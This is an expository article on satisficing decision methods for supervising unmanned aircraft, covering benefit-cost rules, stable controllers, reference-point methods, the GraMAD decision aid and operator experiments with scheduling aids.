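A rule that accepts S when Q is available seems too lenient. In *A Theory of Satisficing Decisions and Control*, Goodrich, Stirling and Frost (1998) call an option strongly satisficing if it passes the benefit-cost test and belongs to the Pareto set, meaning that no other option dominates it. With *b* = 1, this stricter test removes S and leaves P, Q, R and T. T remains because no other route covers as much.

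In the opening example, strong satisficing would remove schedule D because B dominates it, but the planner can do this only after finding B. Testing D against the mission's goals requires only D's own time and risk. *Satisficing Revisited* therefore makes the benefit-cost test compulsory and leaves the search for dominating options for when there is time. The order matters because an option can belong to the Pareto set and still be unacceptable.

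A controller must pick one option from the set. The usual choice in the 1998 paper is the option with the largest value of *μ*ₐ − *b* × *μ*ₗ, called "most discriminating". That option is P when *b* = 2 and R when *b* = 1. No value of *b* selects Q, although Q is the only route that meets the fixed thresholds. *Satisficing Revisited* states that every option in the Pareto set wins under some weighting, but the 1998 proof requires smoothly curved benefit and cost functions, which a list of separate routes does not have.

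Comparing benefit with cost also requires a common scale. In 1998, Goodrich and colleagues scaled both to have the same total across all the options, so that each option has a share of the total benefit and a share of the total cost. Q has 17.6 per cent of the five routes' combined coverage and 14.5 per cent of their combined risk, so it passes with *b* = 1, as do P and R.

If T is removed from the list, Q's share of the coverage becomes 24.5 per cent and its share of the risk 24.8 per cent, so Q fails, even though Q itself has not changed and T had already failed the test. The 1998 paper applied its scaling to a continuous range of control settings, where options are not added or removed one at a time. A planner that keeps adding routes to a list would do better with a fixed scale, because otherwise a route could switch between passing and failing while the operator is looking at it.

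### Controllers that are provably stable

Most of the later mathematics concerns controllers, the software in a vehicle's inner loops that keeps it steady and on course. The 1998 paper compared satisficing and optimal controllers on two standard problems. In the first, which penalises both deviation from a target and control effort, a satisficing controller that looked one step ahead incurred a total penalty about 4 per cent higher than the optimum.

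The other was Zermelo's problem, in which a ship must cross strong currents to reach an island as quickly as possible. The controller needed two steps of lookahead to find that crossing to the other side of the current would speed the ship up, and the journey then took about 17 per cent longer than the best possible one. Accepting a "good enough" solution does not always reduce computation. The satisficing controller needed more here because it had no ready formula and had to search through the possible headings.

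Both losses came from looking only a short way ahead. Goodrich and colleagues proved that if the controller looks ahead to the end of the problem, its most discriminating choice is the optimal one in both kinds of problem. Their method was more useful when the future was unknown. In another simulation, it swung a pendulum on a cart from hanging to upright while the pendulum's mass changed at random. Computing an optimal solution in advance would have required knowing every future mass.

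Such simulations do not guarantee that a controller is stable, meaning that it always brings the system back to its target. Beard, Young and Stirling (2001), in *Nonlinear regulation using the satisficing paradigm*, built stability into the rule. They used a control Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that some available control input can always reduce. The benefit of an input is how fast it reduces this measure, and its cost is a positive number that grows with deviation and effort. If every input the controller uses has a benefit of at least *b* times its cost, the measure must keep falling until the system reaches the target.

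A small example comes from Gouvêa, Lizarralde and Beard, in *Control of Passive Systems using the Satisficing Paradigm*, who adapted the method to systems that cannot release more energy than they have received and stored. The output *y* should return to zero, and the controller pushes it back with an input of −*k* × *y*, where *k* is called the gain. The benefit is the energy the controller removes, *ky*². The cost is *y*² for the deviation plus *k*²*y*² for the effort. Dividing by *y*² gives the test

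*k* ≥ *b*(1 + *k*²).

With *b* = 0.4, every gain between 0.5 and 2 passes. With *b* = 0.5, only *k* = 1 passes, and with a higher *b*, no gain does. A gain of 3 would also bring the output back to zero, but at *b* = 0.4 it uses too much effort for what it achieves. At *b* = 0.4, the designer can therefore choose any gain between 0.5 and 2, for example to get a faster response, without proving stability again.

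Curtis and Beard (2004), in *Satisficing*, described all the stabilising controllers for a given Lyapunov function in terms of two functions that a designer can tune for performance. Ren and Beard applied similar mathematics to unmanned aircraft following a path. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its speed must stay between two positive limits. Ren and Beard worked out which commands within those limits reduce the tracking error.

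These results leave open which member of the set to use. In a simulation of a satellite turning to a new orientation, Gouvêa and colleagues picked the input with the lowest predicted cost one step ahead. Han and Modares (2020), in *A Satisficing Control Design Framework with Safety and Performance Guarantees*, searched for the member that performs best over the long run. For safety, their controller must keep the system out of a forbidden region despite disturbances of limited size, but it may relax its performance requirement by an amount *δ*.

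The algorithm starts from a controller that is already safe. It calculates that controller's long-run cost while keeping *δ* as small as possible, then looks for a lower-cost controller with the smallest correction that keeps it safe, and repeats. It treats safety as a constraint and performance as an aspiration level that can move when the two conflict. Han and Modares guarantee safety in every case but stability only when it does not conflict with safety. For instance, if the target lies behind an obstacle, the vehicle might stay safe but never arrive.

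All of these guarantees concern how well a vehicle follows its commands. A stable controller will fly route T as accurately as route Q, and the planner and the operator still choose between them.

### Feasible first, better second

Some algorithms mainly look for a plan that satisfies every constraint, and improve its objective value along the way. A typical feasibility-seeking algorithm starts at any point, moves to the nearest point that satisfies one constraint, then to the nearest point that satisfies the next, and cycles through the constraints until it converges. Superiorization adds small steps between these moves, each in a direction that lowers the objective function. The added steps shrink fast enough that their total length is finite, so a suitable algorithm still ends at a feasible point.

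According to *GPU-accelerated superiorization on constrained physical problems with SupPy* (2026), superiorization adds steps to an algorithm with the aim of reaching a lower objective value than the algorithm would reach without them, but not necessarily the lowest possible value. *Strong convergence, perturbation resilience and superiorization of Generalized Modular String-Averaging* (2026) uses the same standard and extends the convergence theory to algorithms built from infinitely many different operations.

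The extra steps usually help in practice, but in some known cases they make the final result worse. In *A new theorem of alternatives leading to sufficient conditions*, Barshad and Censor (2025, revised July 2026) compare the algorithm with and without the extra steps from the same starting point. They prove that, if both versions converge, either the version with extra steps ends with an objective value at least as good as the other's, or it ends with a worse one and, from some point on, the two searches get closer together at every step. So if there continue to be steps at which the distance does not shrink, however long the searches run, the extra steps have not made the result worse. Nobody can generally check this condition while the algorithm is running.

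The theory also covers constraints that contradict each other. In one example, the first coordinate of a point must equal both 1 and −1. The objective improves as the second coordinate increases, and neither constraint restricts that coordinate. The ordinary algorithm starts at the compromise (0, 0) and stays there. With extra steps of total length 3, the search ends at (0, 3). Steps of total length 10 would have reached (0, 10), so the quality of the answer depends entirely on how much extra movement the designer allowed.

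Barshad and Censor cite Simon in support of superiorization, which does resemble satisficing because it puts feasibility first and seeks only limited improvement. However, it sets no aspiration level for the objective, so a result can be "superior" and still too poor for the mission. The theory also assumes that the objective is convex, meaning roughly that it has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck, and that the search can move smoothly in any direction. An aircraft either visits a target or does not, so the theorems do not directly apply to most schedules an operator has to approve.

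### Room for error

The five routes have exact risks, but real estimates can be badly wrong. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed robust satisficing as part of info-gap decision theory. This method calculates how wrong the estimates could be before each option stopped being good enough, then recommends the option that can tolerate the largest error.

Suppose the mission needs at least 50 per cent coverage and can tolerate a risk of up to 50 per cent. The estimates for Q, R and S meet both requirements. Q's estimated risk is 28 per cent, and its true risk could be 79 per cent higher than this estimate before Q exceeded the limit. This margin is 43 per cent for S and 25 per cent for R, so the method recommends Q. A planner that maximised coverage within the risk limit would recommend R.

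*Robust satisficing decision making for unmanned aerial vehicle complex missions* (Ji, Niu and Shen, 2016) applies this idea to unmanned aircraft. Its method finds the most robust plan that meets the mission's requirements. It models the mission as a Markov decision process, a sequence of choices whose results are partly random.

Critics, most persistently the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, object that the method measures robustness outwards from an estimate that its supporters regard as unreliable. If nobody has good information about the threats on route Q, the true risk could be three times the estimate, which a margin of 79 per cent would not cover. Sniedovich also argues that the method is a version of maximin, the long-established rule of choosing the option whose worst case is best. The method is more convincing for deciding how much slack to leave when the estimates are roughly right.

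### Is it only optimisation under another name?

Ji and colleagues call their formulation a "robust satisficing optimization problem", and many other satisficing methods also maximise something. A more general argument holds that every satisficing rule is a form of optimisation. For any satisficing set *S*, an indicator function gives an option a score of 1 if it belongs to *S* and 0 otherwise. Maximising that score always picks a member of *S*, provided *S* has any. With the fixed thresholds, Q scores 1 and the other routes score 0. With *b* = 2, P, Q and R tie for first place.

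The mathematics is correct, but somebody must decide what belongs in *S* before the indicator function can be written down. The function gives no reason for requiring 50 per cent coverage instead of 40. An objective function such as minutes of flight, by contrast, can rank plans before anyone has decided which ones are acceptable.

The equivalence also fails when no option is good enough. If the mission requires 70 per cent coverage at no more than 30 per cent risk, all five routes score 0. Each is therefore technically optimal, and a planner that returned any maximiser could recommend T. Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, argue that nobody can rationally choose an option without knowing that it is good enough, even if they know of nothing better. The operator might do best to reject all five routes and ask for another, or ask the commander whether 60 per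 cent coverage would be enough.

The two approaches also need different information. The planner can establish that Q meets the thresholds from Q's coverage and risk alone. To establish that Q has the best score under an ordinary objective function, it must also know something about every other route, if only that none of them scores higher. It needs the same kind of information to place Q in a near-optimal set, which contains the options within a stated margin of the best score. The indicator function is an exception only because its highest possible value is known in advance, so the planner can stop as soon as it finds an option that scores 1.

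A defender of optimisation can reply that the stopping point can also be optimised. Searching takes time, so the planner should stop when the likely gain from another minute of search is smaller than the harm from the delay. This approach is sensible when the planner's designers can estimate both. Goodrich and colleagues object that it yields the best answer only under a modified criterion, and that its advocates do not explain how a decision-maker in the middle of a task would choose that criterion. Simon's house seller had the same difficulty in calculating the best price to hold out for.

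The objection is on stronger ground with the benefit-cost rule, because Goodrich and colleagues derive that rule by optimising. They imagine every possible way of sorting options into accepted and rejected. Each accepted option earns *λ* times its benefit, and each rejected option earns (1 − *λ*) times the cost it would have incurred, where *λ* is a weight between 0 and 1. The total is highest if the rule accepts exactly those options for which

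*λμ*ₐ ≥ (1 − *λ*)*μ*ₗ.

This is the benefit-cost rule with *b* = (1 − *λ*)/*λ*, so *b* = 2 corresponds to a *λ* of one third. Its proponents acknowledge that the rule is justified by optimality one level up, in the choice of how to decide, but maintain that the person applying it still only compares an option's benefit with its cost.

That defence works for the person applying the rule but not for its designer, who must still choose *λ*. The designer of a planner with an objective function makes a similar choice when setting weights. Fixed thresholds remove the need for *λ*, but someone must still decide how much coverage the mission needs and how much risk is acceptable.

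## How can an optimiser lead an operator to an acceptable choice?

Objective functions, benefit-cost rules and fixed thresholds all need numbers that reflect what the operator wants. In an interactive search, the operator sets those numbers while looking at the plans they produce. The operator states some preferences, and the computer finds the plan that best meets them. If the operator judges that the plan is not good enough, they change the preferences and the computer optimises again.

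Charny and Sheridan built GraMAD, the decision aid from their two-person trial, around this kind of search. They believed that people shape their preferences partly by looking at the options, whereas classical utility theory assumes that seeing the options does not change preferences. For example, an operator may not know whether to insist on less than 30 per cent risk until they see how much coverage they would lose by doing so.

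### One round of the search

GraMAD treats a plan as a path through a network of points, like the crop duster's chain of squares, and adds up each attribute along the path. The operator gives every attribute a weight and, if they wish, a limit. The computer then looks for the path with the highest value of

*F* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*a*ₘ

among the paths that respect all the limits. Here *a*ᵢ is the path's total for attribute *i*, with a minus sign if less is better, and *w*ᵢ is the weight on that attribute. The weights add up to 1. A limit is a minimum for a desirable attribute such as coverage, and a maximum for an undesirable one such as risk. The operator sets both by moving bars on the screen with a mouse, and the computer shows the totals of its recommended path in the same area as the limits.

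The five search routes from the previous section show how a search might go. A route's score is *w* × coverage − (1 − *w*) × risk, where *w* is the weight on coverage.

| Route | Coverage | Risk | Score if *w* = 0.3 | Score if *w* = 0.5 | Score if *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 10 | **5.0** | 15.0 | 35.0 |
| Q | 60 | 28 | −1.6 | 16.0 | 51.2 |
| R | 90 | 40 | −1.0 | **25.0** | 77.0 |
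| S | 55 | 35 | −8.0 | 10.0 | 46.0 |
| T | 95 | 80 | −27.5 | 7.5 | **77.5** |

An operator who starts with equal weights and no limits gets R. If R's 40 per cent chance of losing the aircraft looks too high, the operator can set a limit of 30 per cent and run the optimiser again. That leaves only P and Q, and Q scores higher, by 16 to 15. If Q looks acceptable, the search ends after two rounds.

Adding up attributes along a path works well for time and fuel but less well for risk. Two legs that each carry a 10 per cent chance of losing the aircraft have a combined risk of 19 per cent, close to the sum of 20. With ten such legs, the true risk is about 65 per cent, but the sum is 100. Charny and Sheridan acknowledged that adding attributes this way considerably limits the problems GraMAD can handle. They accepted this limit because they mainly wanted to learn which features of an aid help people.

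### A route that no weights can find

The optimiser could not have chosen Q without the limit. With weights alone, P scores best when *w* is below 0.375, R scores best from there up to about 0.889, and T scores best above that. Q scores higher than P only when *w* is above 0.474 and higher than R only when *w* is below 0.286, so it can never outscore both. Yet Q is in the Pareto set, and an operator could have good reasons to want it. S never scores best either, but losing it does not matter because it is worse than Q on both attributes.

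The search skips Q because of how risk and coverage trade off along the list. Going from P to Q adds 18 points of risk and 20 points of coverage, while going from Q to R adds only 12 more points of risk and another 30 of coverage. Any weighting that makes the first step worthwhile therefore makes the second even more worthwhile.

Goodrich and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal option scores highest under some weighting. Their proof doesn't apply here because it assumes that each extra unit of cost brings less benefit than the one before.

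Mixing P and R is better than always flying Q if only the long-run average matters. An operator who flew P on 40 per cent of missions and R on the other 60 per cent would average 70 per cent coverage at 28 per cent risk, while Q covers only 60 per cent at the same risk. A defender of weights could therefore argue that nobody should want Q. That argument doesn't help an operator with a single mission to fly, or one whose rules cap the risk of each flight at 30 per cent, because R breaks that rule every time.

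The operator can reach any option in the Pareto set by setting limits. If the operator asks for at least 60 per cent coverage and at most 28 per cent risk, only Q passes, whatever the weights. Charny and Sheridan relied on Richard Soland's general theorem to this effect. They considered it essential that a decision aid let the operator reach every Pareto option, since only the operator can rule one out.

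In principle, then, GraMAD didn't need weights. But to set limits that single out Q, the operator has to know roughly what Q offers, which the search is supposed to reveal. Charny and Sheridan kept both controls because they thought the combination let people express their wishes more naturally. An operator can use a limit to rule out any risk above 30 per cent, and a weight to ask for more coverage without specifying how much.

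### When the operator asks for too much

An operator who demands at least 80 per cent coverage at no more than 30 per cent risk rules out all five routes. An ordinary optimiser would correctly report that no solution exists, but this gives the operator little help. *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (Wierzbicki, 1980) proposed a way to find a useful answer in such cases, now known as the reference-point method.

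Wierzbicki started from an idealised organisation in which a boss sets an aspiration level for each objective and the staff work out plans. If the levels are out of reach, the staff come as close as they can. If the levels are just attainable, the staff meet them exactly. If the levels can be exceeded, the staff improve on them without repeatedly asking the boss how to share out the surplus. They never propose a plan that another plan clearly beats. The boss can accept the result or change the levels. In a decision aid, the operator is the boss and the optimiser is the staff, much like the research staff to which Sheridan compared his decision aid.

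To turn this into a calculation, the planner works out a margin for each attribute, meaning how far an option beats the aspiration level. The margin is negative if the option falls short. In the simplest version, the planner recommends the option whose smallest margin is largest. These are the margins when the operator asks for 80 per cent coverage and 30 per cent risk:

| Route | Coverage margin | Risk margin | Smallest margin |
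|---|---|---|---|
| P | −40 | +20 | −40 |
| Q | −20 | +2 | −20 |
| R | +10 | −10 | **−10** |
| S | −25 | −5 | −25 |
| T | +15 | −50 | −50 |

The planner recommends R. The figure of −10 means that even the closest route misses one of the levels by 10 points. A positive figure would mean that a route could meet every level with a margin.

The operator may decide that R is still too dangerous and ask for 70 per cent coverage at 25 per cent risk. The recommendation then changes to Q, which misses the coverage level by 10 points and the risk level by 3, because R now misses the risk level by 15. So the method can find Q without weights, even when the operator doesn't know that Q exists.

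It can also find any other option in the Pareto set. If the operator's levels match a Pareto option exactly, all of that option's margins are zero. Another option could do better only if it had a positive margin on every attribute, and by definition no option is better than a Pareto option on every attribute. The argument doesn't depend on diminishing returns, so it works for lists of routes. Wierzbicki concluded that the boss keeps full control of the result by moving the aspiration levels, however the staff choose to measure closeness.

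### Coming close or doing better

The reference-point method grew out of goal programming, an older technique that looks for the option closest to a goal. Wierzbicki (1982), the journal version of the 1980 paper, describes the new method as a generalisation of goal programming. The two differ when the goal is too modest. If the operator asks for 55 per cent coverage at 35 per cent risk, S matches the request exactly, so its distance from the goal is zero and goal programming recommends it. The reference-point method recommends Q, which beats the request by 5 percentage points on coverage and 7 on risk.

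Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, calls this behaviour "quasi-satisficing". Simon's decision-maker stops once every aspiration level has been met, which Wierzbicki attributes to a certain human laziness. That reason does not apply to a computer, which can keep improving the plan with little effort from the operator. This is one way to help the operator who was content with schedule D when B was both faster and safer, since the planner would never recommend D if B was among the schedules it considered.

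The simple rule can, however, recommend a route when a better one is available. Suppose a sixth route, U, offers 85 per cent coverage at 40 per cent risk, which is the same risk as R but less coverage. If the operator asks for 80 per cent coverage at 30 per cent risk, R and U both have a smallest margin of −10, and the planner could recommend either. Wierzbicki warns that such ties are common in practical problems and that the simple rule should be used with extreme care, if at all.

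A common remedy is to add a small fraction of the sum of the margins to the smallest margin. R's margins add up to 0 and U's to −5. With a fraction of 1 per cent, R scores −10 and U scores −10.05, so R ranks above U. The remedy also rules out a few Pareto options. With two attributes and the same fraction, the planner will never recommend an option if giving up one point on one attribute would gain more than 101 points on the other. Wierzbicki doesn't consider this a loss, because people rarely object to giving up a little of one thing for much more of another.

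Margins in different units are harder to compare. In the example of the four schedules, suppose the operator asks for 45 minutes and 6 per cent risk. Schedule B beats these levels by 11 minutes and 1 percentage point, and C beats them by 3 minutes and 3 points. C's smallest margin is 3 and B's is 1, so the planner recommends C. If the planner measures time in hours, the time margins shrink to 0.18 for B and 0.05 for C, and it recommends B. The rule therefore still contains an unstated exchange rate between time and risk.

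Charny and Sheridan made the same objection in general terms. Without a utility function, they wrote, there is no proper measure of closeness between options. Wierzbicki answers that the measure matters much less than the aspiration levels, because the operator can correct an unwelcome recommendation by adjusting those levels. This is reasonable if the operator has time for another round, but if the operator accepts the first recommendation, the choice of units may have determined whether that was B or C.

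Wierzbicki's full procedure makes this less likely by showing several options in each round. Before the first round, the computer shows the best and worst values of each attribute to give the operator some idea of what to ask for. After each request, it recommends one option. It then raises each aspiration level in turn and recommends an option for each of these harder requests. Each increase equals the distance between the original request and the first recommendation.

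If the operator requests 80 per cent coverage and 30 per cent risk, the optimiser first recommends R, about 14 points away in a straight line. Raising the coverage level by that distance, to 94, gives R again, and tightening the risk level by the same distance, to 16, gives Q. The operator therefore sees both R and Q after a single request. The extra options are spread widely across the Pareto set when the request is far from anything available, and are small variations on the same plan when it is close.

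### Which limit should give way?

GraMAD used a similar idea when no path met all the limits. It treated the limits as aspiration levels and recommended the path closest to them, using the operator's weights to measure closeness. It also advised the operator on what to change next, which Charny and Sheridan called sensitivity analysis. They had noticed that people don't easily understand what weights mean or what values to give them, and they wanted to keep operators from changing the settings blindly.

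For each weight, GraMAD displayed the range over which the recommendation would stay the same. With equal weights and no limits, for example, the operator would learn that R remains the best route for any weight on coverage between 0.375 and 0.889, so moving the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 would not change the recommendation. With risk limited to 30 per cent, the recommendation is Q for any weight above 0.474. This range starts just below the current setting of 0.5, so the operator knows that the choice between P and Q is close.

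Each range applies when the operator changes only one weight directly. With more than two attributes, changing several weights at once can produce a new recommendation even if each stays within its own range. A wide range doesn't prove that an option is a good compromise, and Q would never appear in ranges for weights alone.

When the limits were impossible to meet, GraMAD showed how far the operator would have to relax each one for some option to pass. For 80 per cent coverage at 30 per cent risk, there are two ways out:

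| Change to one limit | Amount | Route that becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a risk of 40 per cent | 10 points | R |
| Accept coverage of 60 per cent | 20 points | Q |

This is more informative than a single closest route. An operator who can't accept more risk can choose Q immediately if the mission can tolerate less coverage. Sometimes both limits have to change. For example, if the operator wants 99 per cent coverage at 5 per cent risk, no route meets either limit. GraMAD gave advice only for limits that could solve the problem if changed alone.

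The smallest change on such a list might be to enter a no-fly zone for two minutes, so designers have to mark which limits the operator is authorised to relax.

*Trading Places*, by Barbulescu, Howe and colleagues, examines scheduling for the US Air Force's satellite control network, where requests for time can routinely exceed the resources available. When they do, the scheduler has to recommend a schedule that leaves some requests out. The best method tested was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of schedules, combines parts of the better ones and repeats the process. Most earlier methods from artificial intelligence had either built one schedule step by step or repaired an existing one.

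A schedule like this is a starting point for giving an operator the kind of advice GraMAD gave. The operator can't tell from the number of omitted requests whether any was urgent, or whether its sender would have accepted a later time. If the program also showed which change would make room for each omitted request, the operator could decide which sender to disappoint.

NASA staff used an aid of this general type to draw up daily activity plans for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes the software, which handled constraints, scheduling and reasoning about time. "Mixed-initiative" means that the person and the program both contribute to the plan. Daily planning leaves more time for exchanges between the two than the minute available to the operator with four aircraft.

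### What happened when two people tried it

Charny and Sheridan found no published experiments in which people used a general-purpose aid like GraMAD. Developers usually tested such aids on a simulated user, a program with a fixed utility function. This kind of test can show whether a search finds the right option, but it assumes that a right option exists before the search begins, which Charny and Sheridan doubted.

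Their own experiment had two participants, each of whom solved six problems with no time limit. One problem was to plan a holiday trip that offered free hotel nights, meals and theatre tickets in exchange for hours of queueing and political gatherings, and another was the election tour. Three of the problems had real consequences. In one, the participant would receive sweets, fruit and chocolate but have to do knee-bends and memorise lines of poetry.

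In the holiday problem, 94 of the 161 possible routes belonged to the Pareto set. With five attributes, most options are better than each of the others on at least one, so removing the dominated options left the participants with more than half the list.

Charny and Sheridan tested three displays, each on two of the problems. The first was a map with coloured bars at each stop showing what it offered. The second showed every option as a point inside a set of cubes, one for each combination of three attributes, and the participant could rotate and enlarge the cubes. The third let the participant save up to nine recommendations as bar charts and compare them, but it had no picture of the whole problem.

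Neither participant found the map useful. Charny and Sheridan suspected this was because only the totals mattered in these problems, not where along the route each benefit or cost arose. A map could be much more useful for aircraft, where the order of the stops affects fuel and deadlines. One participant strongly preferred the cubes and didn't find the saved charts useful. The other relied on the saved charts and felt he hadn't fully understood the cubes. Both wanted all three displays in one system.

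With only two people, such preferences can't show which display is better. If half of all operators liked the map, two randomly chosen participants would both dislike it a quarter of the time. Each display also came with different problems and always in the same order, so a dull problem could have made a good display look bad. There is also no obvious way to score the results, because nobody knew the correct choice for each participant, and a short session could mean either that the aid worked well or that the person was fed up with it.

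In the map problems, participants guessed the best route twice before using the full aid, first from the map alone and then after adjusting the weights to see which stops lit up. Comparing these guesses with the final choices would have given the most direct evidence of whether GraMAD changed anyone's mind, but Charny and Sheridan did not report that comparison.

Two participants are enough to show that certain behaviour occurs and that designers shouldn't rule it out. Both at first expected the weights to be enough, then learned to use weights and limits together. One set limits to narrow the options to a small group, then used the weights to choose among them. The other used limits to keep undesirable attributes low and weights to increase desirable ones. An aid with only one of the two controls would have hindered both strategies.

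Charny and Sheridan also looked for a rule to predict when a participant would stop searching, but found no simple one. In the holiday problem, one participant asked for 17 recommendations. An operator with a minute to decide would have about three and a half seconds for each of those rounds. The number of rounds seemed to depend mostly on how interesting the participant found the problem. Surprisingly, the three problems with real rewards were the least interesting, perhaps because the rewards were so small. The participants didn't much care whether they got 10 nickels or 25 and concentrated on avoiding the unpleasant tasks. In the knee-bend problem, one participant chose to do nothing and receive nothing.

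None of the six problems in 1986 involved controlling a vehicle, although the satisficing technique that Sheridan reported in 1984 did. The stakes and time pressure in a military mission are also very different. The results therefore don't show whether an operator with several aircraft in the air would search for as long or would take the first recommendation that looked safe.

GraMAD's controls suited some of the participants' own formulas better than others. Equal weights on Democrats and independents, and none on other voters, would come close to the rule one participant used for the election tour. But no fixed weights could reproduce the same participant's ratio of coupons to time.

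A search in rounds can still find the option with the best ratio. An operator who wants the most coverage per point of risk might start with route R, which has a ratio of 90 to 40, or 2.25. If the operator then counts each point of risk as 2.25 points of coverage, the best route is P, with a ratio of 4. P is still the best route when each point of risk counts as 4 points of coverage, so the search ends. This works because the option with the highest ratio always ranks first when the exchange rate equals that ratio. But few people would think of doing this, and Charny and Sheridan planned to let users enter their own formulas instead.

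Both participants kept the sensitivity advice switched on throughout. One found the advice about limits more useful, and the other relied on the ranges for the weights. The first participant often changed all the weights at once while keeping each within its range, hoping the combination would produce something new. He was also upset whenever his limits could not be met, and said the closest option the computer offered then was not very useful to him.

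He also noticed that the bar charts were misleading for comparing saved options. To make small differences visible, GraMAD drew each bar from the lowest available value instead of zero, which was fine for setting limits. But if the lowest risk is 10 per cent, a bar for 40 per cent would be three times as long as a bar for 20 per cent. Charny and Sheridan changed the saved charts so that all bars started at zero.

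Charny and Sheridan also tried Wierzbicki's approach in informal trials, but did not report how many people took part. They fixed the weights in advance and let people set only aspiration levels. People had trouble deciding where to move the levels after seeing a recommendation. Charny and Sheridan concluded that people also need a relative control, such as a weight, to push a recommendation in the direction they want.

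Wierzbicki had written, without giving figures, that decision-makers in practice soon settle on one of the options the computer generates. The informal trials don't quite contradict this, because GraMAD returned only one recommendation for each request. Wierzbicki's procedure would have returned as many as five more in a problem with five attributes, and those extra options might have shown people which way to change their requests.

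## How do operators behave when the computer recommends a schedule?

Charny and Sheridan's participants could search for as long as they liked because nothing went wrong while they searched. An operator with four aircraft in the air has less time to search and can make two opposite mistakes. Suppose, as before, that the mission must finish within 45 minutes at a risk of no more than 6 per cent. Schedule D meets both goals, but an operator who has it may spend so long looking for a better schedule that an aircraft misses its target. Another operator may accept schedule A because the planner recommends it, without noticing that its risk is 8 per cent.

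### An aid that seemed to make things worse

Cummings and Mitchell tested the four scheduling aids on 12 people, three for each aid, in their simulator, MAUVE. Nine were Air Force officers or in officer training. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person supervised four aircraft through two half-hour missions. One mission contained 7 unexpected events, such as a new target, a new threat area or an aircraft failure. The other contained 13, sometimes two or three within a minute. Participants earned points for destroying the right targets and assessing the damage. They lost points for hitting the wrong targets, flying through threat areas or bringing aircraft home late.

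Scores did not differ significantly between the aids in the quieter mission. In the busier one, people did worst with the level 4 aid, which flagged future bottlenecks and recommended changes to relieve them. People who had only a table of times, with no timeline or advice, scored higher on average.

The number of unexpected events clearly affected the scores (F(1, 9.9) = 19.40, *p* = 0.001). The effect of the level of automation was not statistically significant at the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05 (F(3, 10.8) = 3.04, *p* = 0.076). If the four aids were equally good, differences at least this large would occur about 8 times in 100.

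With only three people per aid, one confused participant's score makes up a third of the group's average. Even if two aids were equally good, all three users of one would score below all three users of the other 10% of the time by chance, counting both directions.

Accounts of the same 12 people also differ on how the level 4 aid compared with the others in the busier mission. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, found it significantly worse than only the level 6 aid (*p* = 0.032). Cummings and Mitchell report it as significantly worse than all three. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, give *p* = 0.027 for the comparison with the coloured timeline.

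The scores alone do not support a firm conclusion, but the researchers also recorded participants' behavior, which suggests why the aid might have failed.

### Chasing a better schedule

People with the level 4 aid kept asking for later times at their targets. In the busier mission they averaged 27 requests each, almost one a minute, although the researchers had told them during training to use requests sparingly. The difference in requests among the four aids was again only marginally significant (*p* = 0.096).

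The original plan needed little improvement, because every aircraft would reach every target with 30 seconds to spare if nothing unexpected happened. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that participants had fixated on optimising the whole schedule and neglected more urgent tasks.

The aid's design could have encouraged this. The aid highlighted a predicted bottleneck by dimming everything else on the timeline. Bottlenecks predicted five minutes ahead were very likely to happen, while those predicted 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less certain, but both looked the same on the screen. Participants knew that distant predictions were less reliable, but when they were busy, they treated all the predictions as equally likely.

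Suppose a flagged bottleneck has a 90 per cent chance of happening if it is 5 minutes away and a 30 per cent chance if it is 15 minutes away. An operator who clears ten of each will, on average, have needed to clear nine of the near ones but only three of the distant ones. The operator could not simply wait for a better prediction, because later requests were less likely to succeed.

The recommendations were also only locally good. Suppose that aircraft 1 and 2 are both due to fire at 12:10, and the operator follows the aid's advice to delay aircraft 1 until 12:14. This clears the conflict, but aircraft 3 may also be due to fire at 12:14, or aircraft 1 may now be late for its next target. If so, the aid flags the new conflict and the operator asks for another delay, a cycle that may never end if the operator wants a timeline with no conflicts.

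A conflict meant that two aircraft would need the operator at about the same time, which was not necessarily a serious problem because the operator might well cope with both. But an aircraft running late was certain to miss its target unless the operator intervened. The timeline also showed late arrivals, but Cummings and colleagues argue that they were much harder to notice than conflicts.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that participants lacked a good stopping rule, a way to decide that the current plan is good enough. Participants often kept asking for a particular delay until they got it. Simon's house seller can turn down one offer and hope for another just as good, but an operator's chances of approval get worse as the deadline approaches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that participants overestimated their chances of a last-minute approval. Participants might have done better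 to give up one target and get the aircraft to the next one on time.

The researchers inferred the wish to optimise from participants' behaviour, but participants may instead have trusted the computer too much. The aid recommended delays, so people who followed its advice would also have requested many of them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because everyone who saw the highlighted bottlenecks also saw the recommendations.

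Mitchell and colleagues observed that many people with the level 4 aid or the plain coloured timeline watched the timeline and rarely looked at the map, and in many cases they flew aircraft straight through threat areas. People with the table of times looked at the map more often because they had to compare the table with a clock on the map screen.

Mitchell and colleagues also measured how long aircraft spent waiting for the operator's help. Operators' failure to notice that an aircraft needed help accounted for 63 per cent of this time in the quieter mission and 72 per cent in the busier one. Participants with more of this unnoticed waiting had much lower scores (*r* = −0.894, *p* < 0.001). Part of that correlation is automatic, because a missed target both added to the waiting time and lowered the score.

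### Letting an aircraft go

In the busier mission, some participants could no longer keep up, a state Cummings and Mitchell call cognitive saturation. A saturated operator fails to combine information from different sources, misjudges how uncertain that information is and does tasks in the wrong order. Some overloaded participants concentrated on fewer aircraft, while others tried to keep managing all four.

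Cummings and Mitchell illustrate each response with one person's mission. One participant became confused about an aircraft's route after a new target appeared, tried several routes and then left the aircraft circling for more than seven minutes. That aircraft missed its three remaining targets, but two of the others followed their plans closely. Another participant tried to manage all four aircraft and missed six targets. One aircraft circled for nearly five minutes before this participant noticed, and another flew through a threat area. Once the participant gave up on hitting more targets with the aircraft that had circled, the other three did much better.

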